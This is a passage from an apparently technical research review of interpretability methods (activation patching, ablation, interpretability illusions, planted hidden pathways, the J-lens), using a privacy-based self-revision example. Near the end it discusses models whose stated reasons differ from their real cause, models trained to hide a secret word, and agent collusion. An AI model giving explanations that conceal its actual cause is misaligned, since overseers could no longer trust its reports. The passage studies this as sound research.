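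The researcher then repeats the experiment in reverse, copying from the spelling run into the privacy run, to test necessity as well as sufficiency. The researcher can also check the code by confirming that an empty patch reproduces the original probability exactly, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does in its study of why models use words they have been told to avoid.

### The four-condition test

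The closest worked model for such an experiment is the study by Li and colleagues of the car-wash question and others with an unstated constraint. Besides the edited version without the constraint, each question has an explicit version with one added sentence that states it. They require four things before they will say that a model has the constraint available and applies it selectively:

- Knowledge: a probe can tell the original questions from the edited ones.
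- Symmetry: the probe is about equally accurate on both.
- Routing: the strength of the probe's signal predicts how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the tempting one.
- Repair: copying an activation from the explicit version raises that preference on the original question, but leaves the edited one nearly unchanged.

The experiment tested two models on 100 scenarios, with a threshold for each condition set in advance. Each patch replaced the whole activation at the prompt's last token, in the layer where the probe was most accurate.

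| Measure | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: probe accuracy | above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: difference in accuracy | within 5 points | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing: rank correlation | above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair: change on original questions | above 1 nat | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Repair: change on edited questions | within 1 nat | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

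In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the average log odds of the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78. Li and colleagues conclude from the null result in GPT-OSS-20B that this model encodes the constraint but does not use it to make the decision.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Before any patching, GPT-OSS-20B's average log odds on the edited questions were 0.05, or nearly even, yet the model answered 87% of those questions correctly. Log odds at the last prompt token may therefore be a poor measure of its eventual answer, perhaps because it normally reasons in writing first. Stating the constraint in the prompt also raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the model can use the constraint somewhere in its computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers at once might succeed where patching one layer failed.

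The routing condition is the weakest of the four. Both models failed it at the chosen layer, including the one that the patch repaired. Li and colleagues define a model as having a bottleneck between knowing and using if it meets the other three conditions and fails this one. Qwen3-14B, which was about equally accurate on original and edited questions, fits that definition, but they call GPT-OSS-20B a textbook routing failure. A weak correlation may also mean only that the probe found a direction the model hardly uses, as Tiwari and colleagues found for truthfulness.

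For the address draft, the knowledge condition would require a probe to tell drafts with a home address from drafts with a shop's address, and symmetry would require similar accuracy on both. Routing would require the log odds of removal to rise with the strength of the signal. To test repair, the researcher would take a draft where the model wrongly keeps the home address and copy in an activation from a prompt that explicitly says the address is private. The model should then remove the home address, and the same patch should leave a shop's address in place.

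This test is better suited to a model that fails to apply a principle than to one that seems to succeed. Li and colleagues copied activations only from the explicit version into the others, so they tested sufficiency. To test necessity, the researcher also needs to patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from a shop-address run into the home-address run.

### Whether the patch copies the answer

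An activation at the last token contains everything the model is about to use for its next word. Copying all of it from the explicit version might transfer the constraint, but it might also transfer the finished answer, "drive". A patch could then raise the log odds by several nats without showing that the model's decision uses the constraint.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about invented worlds, for example one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 97% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 35–53% of the time. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, the researchers replaced the last token's activation with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense. The model then answered 57% correctly, much better than with their control patches. Moving the activation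 along only the direction they had found for the answer changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The successful patch was at layer 27 in a 28-layer model, where the activation is almost the output itself, so it may have worked by copying the other question's yes or no.

Li and colleagues patched Qwen3-14B about two thirds of the way through its layers, which leaves more computation between the patch and the answer. Their edited questions also serve as a control. If the patch had only carried over "drive", it should have pushed the model towards "drive" on those questions by several nats. The average change was 0.84 nats, so the later layers must still have been combining the copied activation with the recipient's own prompt. This rules out the simplest version of the objection on average, although large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out across the 100 scenarios.

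The patching result does not show that the copied activation worked because it contained this particular constraint. An activation from any prompt with an explicit requirement might have had the same effect on the original questions. Li and colleagues mention a control with shuffled donors but give no results for it. They also tested the models' answers on versions of each question with a neutral sentence in place of the constraint, but did not use these versions as donors for patching. They do not report the log odds in the explicit run, so we don't know what share of its advantage the 6.38 nats represent.

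*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes the kind of controls that are missing here. It patches selected attention heads in models that infer a rule from examples. One control takes the donor activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from something other than the tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed mechanism. The study attributes an effect to the mechanism only if the matched donor does better than both controls.

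For the address example, a useful donor would be a run under the privacy principle on a draft that reveals a divorce but contains no address. Because there is no address, the donor's activation should carry no preference between "at" and "through" as the next word. If patching in that activation still makes the recipient run leave out the home address, the activation must contain something more general than the next word. A second donor run, on the same divorce draft but under the tone principle, would show how much of the effect comes from inserting any activation from another run. Researchers can also replace only one direction of the activation, though a narrower patch can produce an interpretability illusion.

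### Controls for position and donor

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give the best example of a position control in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right. They suspected that the model evaluates its answer at the next token, a line break, before reading the request for a rating.

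To test this, they replaced the input vectors for the answer's words with averages from other questions, and the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token. The corrupted and original activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 at both tokens, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference.

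Probes could read the model's confidence at that second token too, so a probe alone is a poor guide to where to patch. A large patching effect can also mislead. Late patches at the token just before the rating restored confidence almost completely, but Kumaran and colleagues expected this because the model turns that token's activation directly into its answer. They put more weight on the earlier effect at the line break.

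They also swapped activations between questions. Giving a high-confidence answer an activation from a low-confidence one lowered its confidence rating, but the swap itself might have disturbed the model. As a control, they gave the same questions an activation from another high-confidence answer. The rating changed much more when the donor's confidence differed, so the activation at the line break carries information about confidence that transfers between unrelated questions. The same design would work for principles if the researcher compared a swap from a tone run into a privacy run with a swap between two privacy runs on different drafts.

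Another of their methods sets the attention between two tokens to zero, so the later token can't take information directly from the earlier one. With a short prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. With a longer prompt it changed none, probably because the information had already spread through the more than a hundred tokens in between. Blocking attention to the line break from all later tokens still changed 20% of ratings with the longer prompt. In self-revision, blocking attention from the revision to the principle would likewise leave an indirect route through the critique, whose tokens have already attended to the principle.

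*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to self-correction and is the closest patching study to self-revision. The model answered a trivia question, judged whether its answer was right and then answered again, which raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged to be wrong, but only 27% of the wrong answers it had judged to be right. A probe at the line break after the first answer predicted the judgement with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best predictor based on the model's visible behaviour. When the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the activation at the line break was enough to bring back the model's ability to detect errors.

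The patching result concerns the judgement, and the evidence about successful correction is weaker. Among wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.614. The task also involves no principle, and the model only checks a fact and doesn't write a critique. Still, the result is a reason to test the token after the address draft, which may already contain an evaluation of the draft before the model has read any principle. The researcher could replace that activation with one from a draft that gives a shop's address. If the home address then stayed in the revision, the revision would depend on an evaluation that came before the privacy principle.

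### Corrections that continue after an ablation

A model can also correct the effect of an intervention openly, in its text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering continued. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% of all answers its new attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved on their first attempts in fewer than 1% of answers.

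The researchers looked for features that responded differently to an answer depending on whether it was paired with its own question or another one. They found 26 and set them all to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% reduction, while the quality of first attempts hardly changed. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features reduced successful corrections by 30–45%.

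This is good evidence that the features contribute to explicit correction, and that most of it can happen without them. Other features may have the same effect, but the text also contributes substantially. The unsteered model, given the off-topic opening, restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. Reading the off-topic words was enough to trigger a correction, so the model did not need to detect the steering internally.

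Something similar could happen to the address. An ablation might make the model write "You can reach her at" and the street name, and the model might then read this text and withdraw it. The log odds at "her" would show that the ablation worked, but the finished revision would contain a correction and possibly no usable address. The researcher should therefore record both the log odds and the finished revision, and count visible restarts separately from revisions that never mention the address. The steering study counted only explicit restarts, so it cannot show how often a model returns to the topic without announcing it.

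### Self-repair and null results

Compensation can also happen without any trace in the text. This is called self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example. Self-repair can also happen because many models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each component uses it. If an ablation shortens the stream by a tenth, rescaling makes everything that remains about 11% larger, including any other signal in favour of removing the address.

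Redundancy has a similar effect, but the copies exist before the ablation. Kumaran and colleagues found this when they repeated their confidence experiments on Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Restoring the activation at the line break still recovered much of the model's confidence, but replacing that activation with an average had no more effect than replacing the one at the next token. The written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially towards its end, and the model could apparently use that instead. Ablation alone would not have revealed the line break's role.

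During self-revision, the model can rebuild a deleted privacy representation from the principle in the prompt and the address in the draft, as well as from the critique.

The resulting loss may be too small to detect. Suppose the representation adds 1.5 nats to the log odds of removing the address, and other components compensate for 70% of the loss when it is ablated, the estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The ablation then lowers the log odds by 0.45 nats. If the effect varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, a test on 100 drafts has a margin of error of about 0.6 nats and would often miss the loss. A test on 1,000 drafts has a margin of about 0.2 nats and would usually detect it, but the researcher would still measure only 30% of the representation's contribution.

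A null result is stronger if the ablation covers every token after the principle and every layer from the chosen one onwards. The researcher can then train a new probe on the later activations to check that the information has not come back. It also helps to ablate several suspected sites together. In their self-correction study, Kumaran and colleagues needed a joint ablation to show that the line break and the last word of the answer share the error signal. The same ablation should have an effect in a case where the representation is known to matter, such as a direct question about whether the draft exposes someone. If it changes the answer to that question but not the revision, the researcher has some reason to think the revision does not need the representation.

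Such a broad ablation is more likely to damage the model, so a positive result should be checked for general damage. Replacing the activations with an average over many drafts, or with those from the tone run, disturbs the model less than setting them to zero. The revised reply should remain coherent, and the model should still correct a spelling mistake or remove a rude remark when given other principles. If the only change is that private details reappear in the text, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

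## How an intervention can succeed through a route the model does not use

Replacing a model's whole activation changes much more than its privacy signal, so researchers often replace only the part that lies along one direction. But the patched model may then remove the address through a pathway that is inactive when it revises normally. If so, the expected output is not evidence of how the model normally makes the revision. This differs from a lack of specificity, where the model does use the direction but the direction represents something broader than privacy.

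### The illusion in two numbers

Suppose a model's state at one token consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt contains the privacy principle and −1 if it contains a principle about tone. Later layers use only the second number, and a higher value makes the model more likely to remove the address. In ordinary runs, however, the second number is always 0, so the state tracks the principle without contributing to the revision.

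The donor run, under the privacy principle, has the state (1, 0), and the recipient run, under the tone principle, has (−1, 0). The researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

patched state = recipient + (v·donor − v·recipient) v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model becomes more likely to remove the address. Copying the donor's whole state would give (1, 0), which changes nothing.

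The patch works because v combines two unrelated directions. The runs differ only in the first number, and that difference sets the size of the patch, but the patch changes both numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first direction disconnected because the model doesn't read it, and the second dormant because it doesn't vary between runs. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

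Testing for necessity along the same direction would not expose the problem. Copying from the tone run into the privacy run gives (0, −1), and ablating v from the privacy run gives (0.5, −0.5). Both interventions lower the second number and make removal less likely. A researcher who ran all three tests would conclude that v is both sufficient and necessary, although the model never uses it.

### The case in GPT-2

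Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". To do this, the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the output expected from the donor's information.

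They ran the search at the last token, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden activations of that layer's feed-forward part. Earlier work had found that this part contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name more likely.

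| What they patched | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its unread component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, replacing the activation along one direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the component of it that the model cannot read. Neither result occurred in the residual stream. Every dimension there is read by some later part of the model, so the researchers counted a component as unread if it was not read by any of three heads known to copy the name.

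Overfitting does not explain the result, because the researchers tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's feed-forward weights with random numbers, so an intervention on the layer can succeed even if the layer has learned nothing relevant.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find directions that affect the output through a route the model does not use in any feed-forward layer between two components that pass information through the residual stream. The layer receives that information as input, so some unread direction in it will vary with the information, and some other direction will be able to write to the output. If a model carries a privacy signal from its critique to its revision through the residual stream, many of the layers in between could appear to carry it too. Makelov and colleagues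 therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that the test of removing the unread component can reject a good direction. Their example, a small network from the original paper, turns a number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x again. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But the network reads only along (0, 2, 1), and removing the unread component of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector produces 20% of the original effect.

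This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one gives the patch its full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but that does not hold for the patch itself. With rescaling, the test also passes the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which it should reject, because removing the unread component and rescaling gives the same unit vector. The test is uninformative in this network because the genuine signal sits in the same state and the remaining component picks it up. It is more useful in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, where patching the whole activation reveals hardly any genuine signal.

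Wu and colleagues also note that patching along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In an earlier study of a different model, they found directions that worked about 85% of the time, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add, correctly, that a change in log odds can look large when behaviour barely changes. For example, a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the log odds. But GPT-2's average preference in this task was about 3.5 nats, so a 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 nats, and three components with the same effect would be enough to reverse the answer.

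Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may simply make the model return the donor's answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact.

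The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name task, patching the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, and patching the feed-forward part changed it in 4%. Geiger, one of Wu's coauthors, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper. The groups disagree mainly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-established case as a discovery about latent structure in the model. That is reasonable if we want to know what could make a model remove an address. But "illusion" is a fair description if we want to know what drove a revision, because a pathway that is inactive during ordinary revisions cannot have caused them.

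It is still possible that the feed-forward part contains two active signals that cancel each other, in which case the patch would disturb one half of a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact in layer after layer.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

In the two-number example, the patched state (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions commonly produce such states. If a model's natural activations fill a disc, combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, up to 1.41 times the radius from its centre. They also measured the distance between natural and altered activations when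 patching with a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

A departure is harmless if the later computation ignores it. It is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway. They demonstrate this with a difference of means, which is also how researchers usually build a privacy direction. In their example, a small network has two natural states for each of two answers:

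- Answer A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Answer B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B state changes the answer to A. But in the first B state, it makes the fourth number negative, which never happens naturally. This activates a unit that is inactive in all four natural states, and that unit alone produces the new answer. In the second B state, the same vector works through a unit that one of the natural A states also uses. One direction can therefore work through the model's usual mechanism on some inputs and through one it does not normally use on others.

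A departure can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the altered state gives answer A in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. Similarly, a privacy patch might remove the address from every test draft but make the model refuse the whole request when a draft mentions a child.

An intervention that works through a hidden pathway can still support the claim that a direction can control the revision, but it undermines the claim that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

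Grant and colleagues reduced departures from natural activations by adding a term to the training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended content. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones while keeping DAS as accurate as before. They stress that these closer activations may still involve a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

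### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on an ordinary model succeed for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' two tasks are choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

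Each planted unit computes

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and can become active only when an intervention pushes the model beyond its usual range. To find out whether a successful intervention relied on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off. If the answer changed back, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

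Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not reveal which interventions had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Among successful interventions on the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21–0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. A value below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation is often enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one.

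Their alternative looks at what happens later in the computation. They record the range of each neuron in the later feed-forward layers during natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and measure how much support for the answer is lost:

reliance = loss of log odds under clamping / typical log odds in natural runs

A harmless departure has no effect on later neurons, so it scores zero. When the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges, this test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 in every model. Some of that accuracy is built into the test setup, because newly added units have a natural range of zero. Clamping them is therefore almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success.

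The test performs worse when the pathway is spread over 128 neurons that each stay within their natural range, so that only their combination is unusual. Its AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones reached 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. No current version of the test is reliable for pathways of this kind.

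Training a direction makes the problem worse. When DAS searched a model with easily detectable planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on them. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share of successes that relied on planted pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers prevented the search from using the model's genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of false successes on the pronoun task, and most of those that remained still relied on the planted pathways.

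They also applied the clamping test to unmodified models. With ordinary patching, differences of means and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. They then excluded the strongest component of the natural signal and trained DAS on the rest. In Pythia-6.9B, the resulting intervention still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The model's genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded component, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common illusions are.

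Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the strongest component excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task depended on neurons whose activations were outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm that the model never uses this route.

These mostly reassuring results cover only one kind of hidden pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their activations was unusual. The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention heads or earlier tokens. This gap is serious for self-revision because the revision draws on the principle and the critique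 through attention.

### When a direction does more than the whole state

In the two-number example, copying the whole state reveals the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose this comparison as a general reference because copying a whole state requires no training and transfers only what the model computed there.

Let Δ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's states, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. For small changes, the effects are:

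effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. In the two-number example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1, the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, and the whole state has an effect of 0. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output the opposite way.

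The largest effect any single direction can have is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). If the whole state has a positive effect and θ is the angle between w and Δ, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of about 80° in the last state before the output on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

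Training with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find such a direction. In the last state of 14 models, DAS trained in the usual way had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When DAS was trained to match the whole-state effect instead, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3%. The usual objective therefore caused most of the excess.

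Inside six smaller models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect where whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, but some were large. In another case, a film review, copying the whole state at one verb produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only along the trained direction at that verb produced 86%. Nearly all of the excess disappeared when the researchers held the model's attention at its values from the unpatched run, so the direction had mainly changed how much the model attended to the verb.

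Directions built by subtracting averages did not show this inflation. Excluding one task where the comparison did not apply, their summed effect was 0.88 times that of the whole state. This is encouraging for privacy directions built in the same way. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps between runs in models without instruction tuning, and they warn that their figures do not apply to steering or ablation. Grant and colleagues' example also shows that a difference of means can activate a hidden pathway without an unusually large effect.

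A direction can be valid even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The comparison shows how much of the effect the model's own state at that site can account for.

They recommend three steps for anyone reporting the effect of a learned direction:

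1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Because a site may work only together with another, also measure what it adds when patched along with one other part of the input at the same layer, and use the larger figure.
2. Report the direction's effect as a ratio to that figure, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole state has no detectable positive effect, do not treat the direction's effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

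In every case, they also repeat the patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

The third step is particularly relevant to principles. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study they took part in, which found that a pretrained model's activations encode the moral framing of a question. The encoding was almost perpendicular to the direction that determines the model's verdict and had no measurable effect on the verdict. By the formula above, a search could still find a direction in those activations that changes the verdict, and a researcher who reported only that direction would conclude that the moral framing mattered.

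### Checks for a privacy direction

In the address example, a researcher could compare several patches at the same place, such as layer 20 at the last token before the revision. Changing the principle from tone to privacy raises the log odds of removing the address by 4 nats in total. The table gives invented results for patches from a privacy run into a tone run.

| Patch | Change in log odds of removal | Change with later neurons clamped |
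|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Difference of means | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Direction trained to remove the address | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Random vector as long as the trained patch | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The trained direction easily beats the random vector and seems to account for 60% of the principle's effect, but the whole activation accounts for only 15%, and clamping removes most of the trained direction's advantage. The result shows that intervening at this site can make the model remove the address. The best estimate of the site's contribution to the ordinary revision is still 0.6 nats, some of which may come from something other than privacy. The difference of means is the better candidate for the privacy signal, although its lower score does not prove that it is that signal.

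To clamp the neurons, the researcher needs their activation ranges from natural runs that end in the same choice. These runs should all be under the privacy principle. If they included runs where the model removed an address out of general caution, the clamp would allow caution-related activity that the privacy principle never causes. The runs also need the same supplied opening, as in ordinary patching.

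Researchers sometimes omit the comparison with a random vector. Reblitz-Richardson removed directions for individual moral values from a 7-billion-parameter model, which selectively disturbed text about those values. Adding the directions also had an effect, which increased with the strength of the addition. Reblitz-Richardson treats these results as preliminary because the study did not test random directions and the largest effects came at strengths well outside the natural range.

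A hidden pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes, so the researcher should also read finished revisions of drafts on quite different topics. If the patch makes the model refuse or change the subject in some of them, it has probably done more than transfer a privacy signal.

### A model whose real reason is known

These checks themselves need testing on models whose revisions have a known cause other than the cited principle. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that would help establish such a mismatch. The paper changes one thing in the prompt and holds everything else constant. An explanation is faithful if it mentions the change when the change altered the decision, and omits it otherwise. This test needs no access to activations, so researchers could use it to confirm the real cause before testing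 any internal method.

For self-revision, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on critiques that always cite privacy. The first copy learns to remove details that expose a private person, while the second learns to remove any line that contains a digit.

| Detail in the draft | Privacy-driven copy | Digit-driven copy |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's home at "14 Mill Lane" | Removes it | Removes it |
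| Colleague's home, "the blue house by the church" | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Café at "14 Mill Lane" | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Café "by the church" | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The second and third rows confirm that training worked. The researcher then asks another team to tell the copies apart using only drafts like those in the first and last rows, where both copies behave identically and write the same critique. A probe would probably detect privacy violations in both copies, since fine-tuning on digits need not erase the model's existing information about addresses. A valid test of use should show that the revision depends on the privacy representation only in the first copy. If intervening on a trained direction appears to work equally well in both, the intervention probably acts through a route that the digit-driven copy does not use.

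The researcher would need many pairs of models with different cues, such as the length of a line or its position in the draft, because fine-tuning can leave traces that identify a copy without revealing its mechanism. The digit-driven copy might also keep some of its original tendency to protect privacy. If it still removed the colleague's home some of the time in the second row, that would be evidence of this tendency, and the correct answer for that copy would be a mixture.

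Some existing models and datasets supply parts of this design. In models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, researchers know what is hidden, but the models do not give a false reason for a decision. Liu and Chen's models contain pathways whose effects the researchers know exactly, but the pathways are inactive on ordinary benchmark prompts. The test model for self-revision instead needs a hidden cue that drives its ordinary revisions.

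*Telling FIBS* comes closer, because a hint changes the model's answer and the reply does not mention the hint. A researcher could adapt this to self-revision without fine-tuning, for example by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the recipient dislikes numbers in messages. The researcher would keep the cases where this sentence makes the model remove the address while the critique still cites only privacy. These cases would be easier to produce than a fine-tuned model and closer to ordinary behaviour. The researcher would know which sentence caused the removal but not which activations carried its effect. The cases could therefore reveal that a test wrongly identifies privacy as the cause, but not whether a test had found the right activations.

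## Whether principles rehearsed in reflection are active in later behaviour

A developer who trains a model to write critiques that cite privacy usually also wants the principle to affect the model's first drafts, which it writes without being asked to reflect. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this idea, using honesty as the principle. They trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect, then examined its behaviour and activations without interrupting it.

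### The words a model is poised to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a model's activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to groups of AI agents and describes the lens's target as information that a model does not output but could if asked.

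A small change to a middle-layer activation x at token t spreads through the later layers. It alters the last layer's activation y at that token and at every later token t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in x and y. In a single text, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to call for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over a thousand short passages of ordinary text:

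J = average of ∂y(t′)/∂x(t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's usual rescaling and the matrix A that turns final activations into token scores:

scores = A · norm(J x)

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that x makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use for steering or ablation. The logit lens, an older method that Phan and colleagues used to read words from their critique vector, leaves out J. Its results are similar to the J-lens's in the last layers but much noisier in earlier ones.

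J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and show the next word in the last few. Readings from the layers in between often include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the readings include "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model is still reading the user's sentence, whereas with 1,000 mg they include "safe".

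There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of token directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few token directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word in the readings could be a by-product that has no effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along two token directions, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows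 "spider". Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the concept, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

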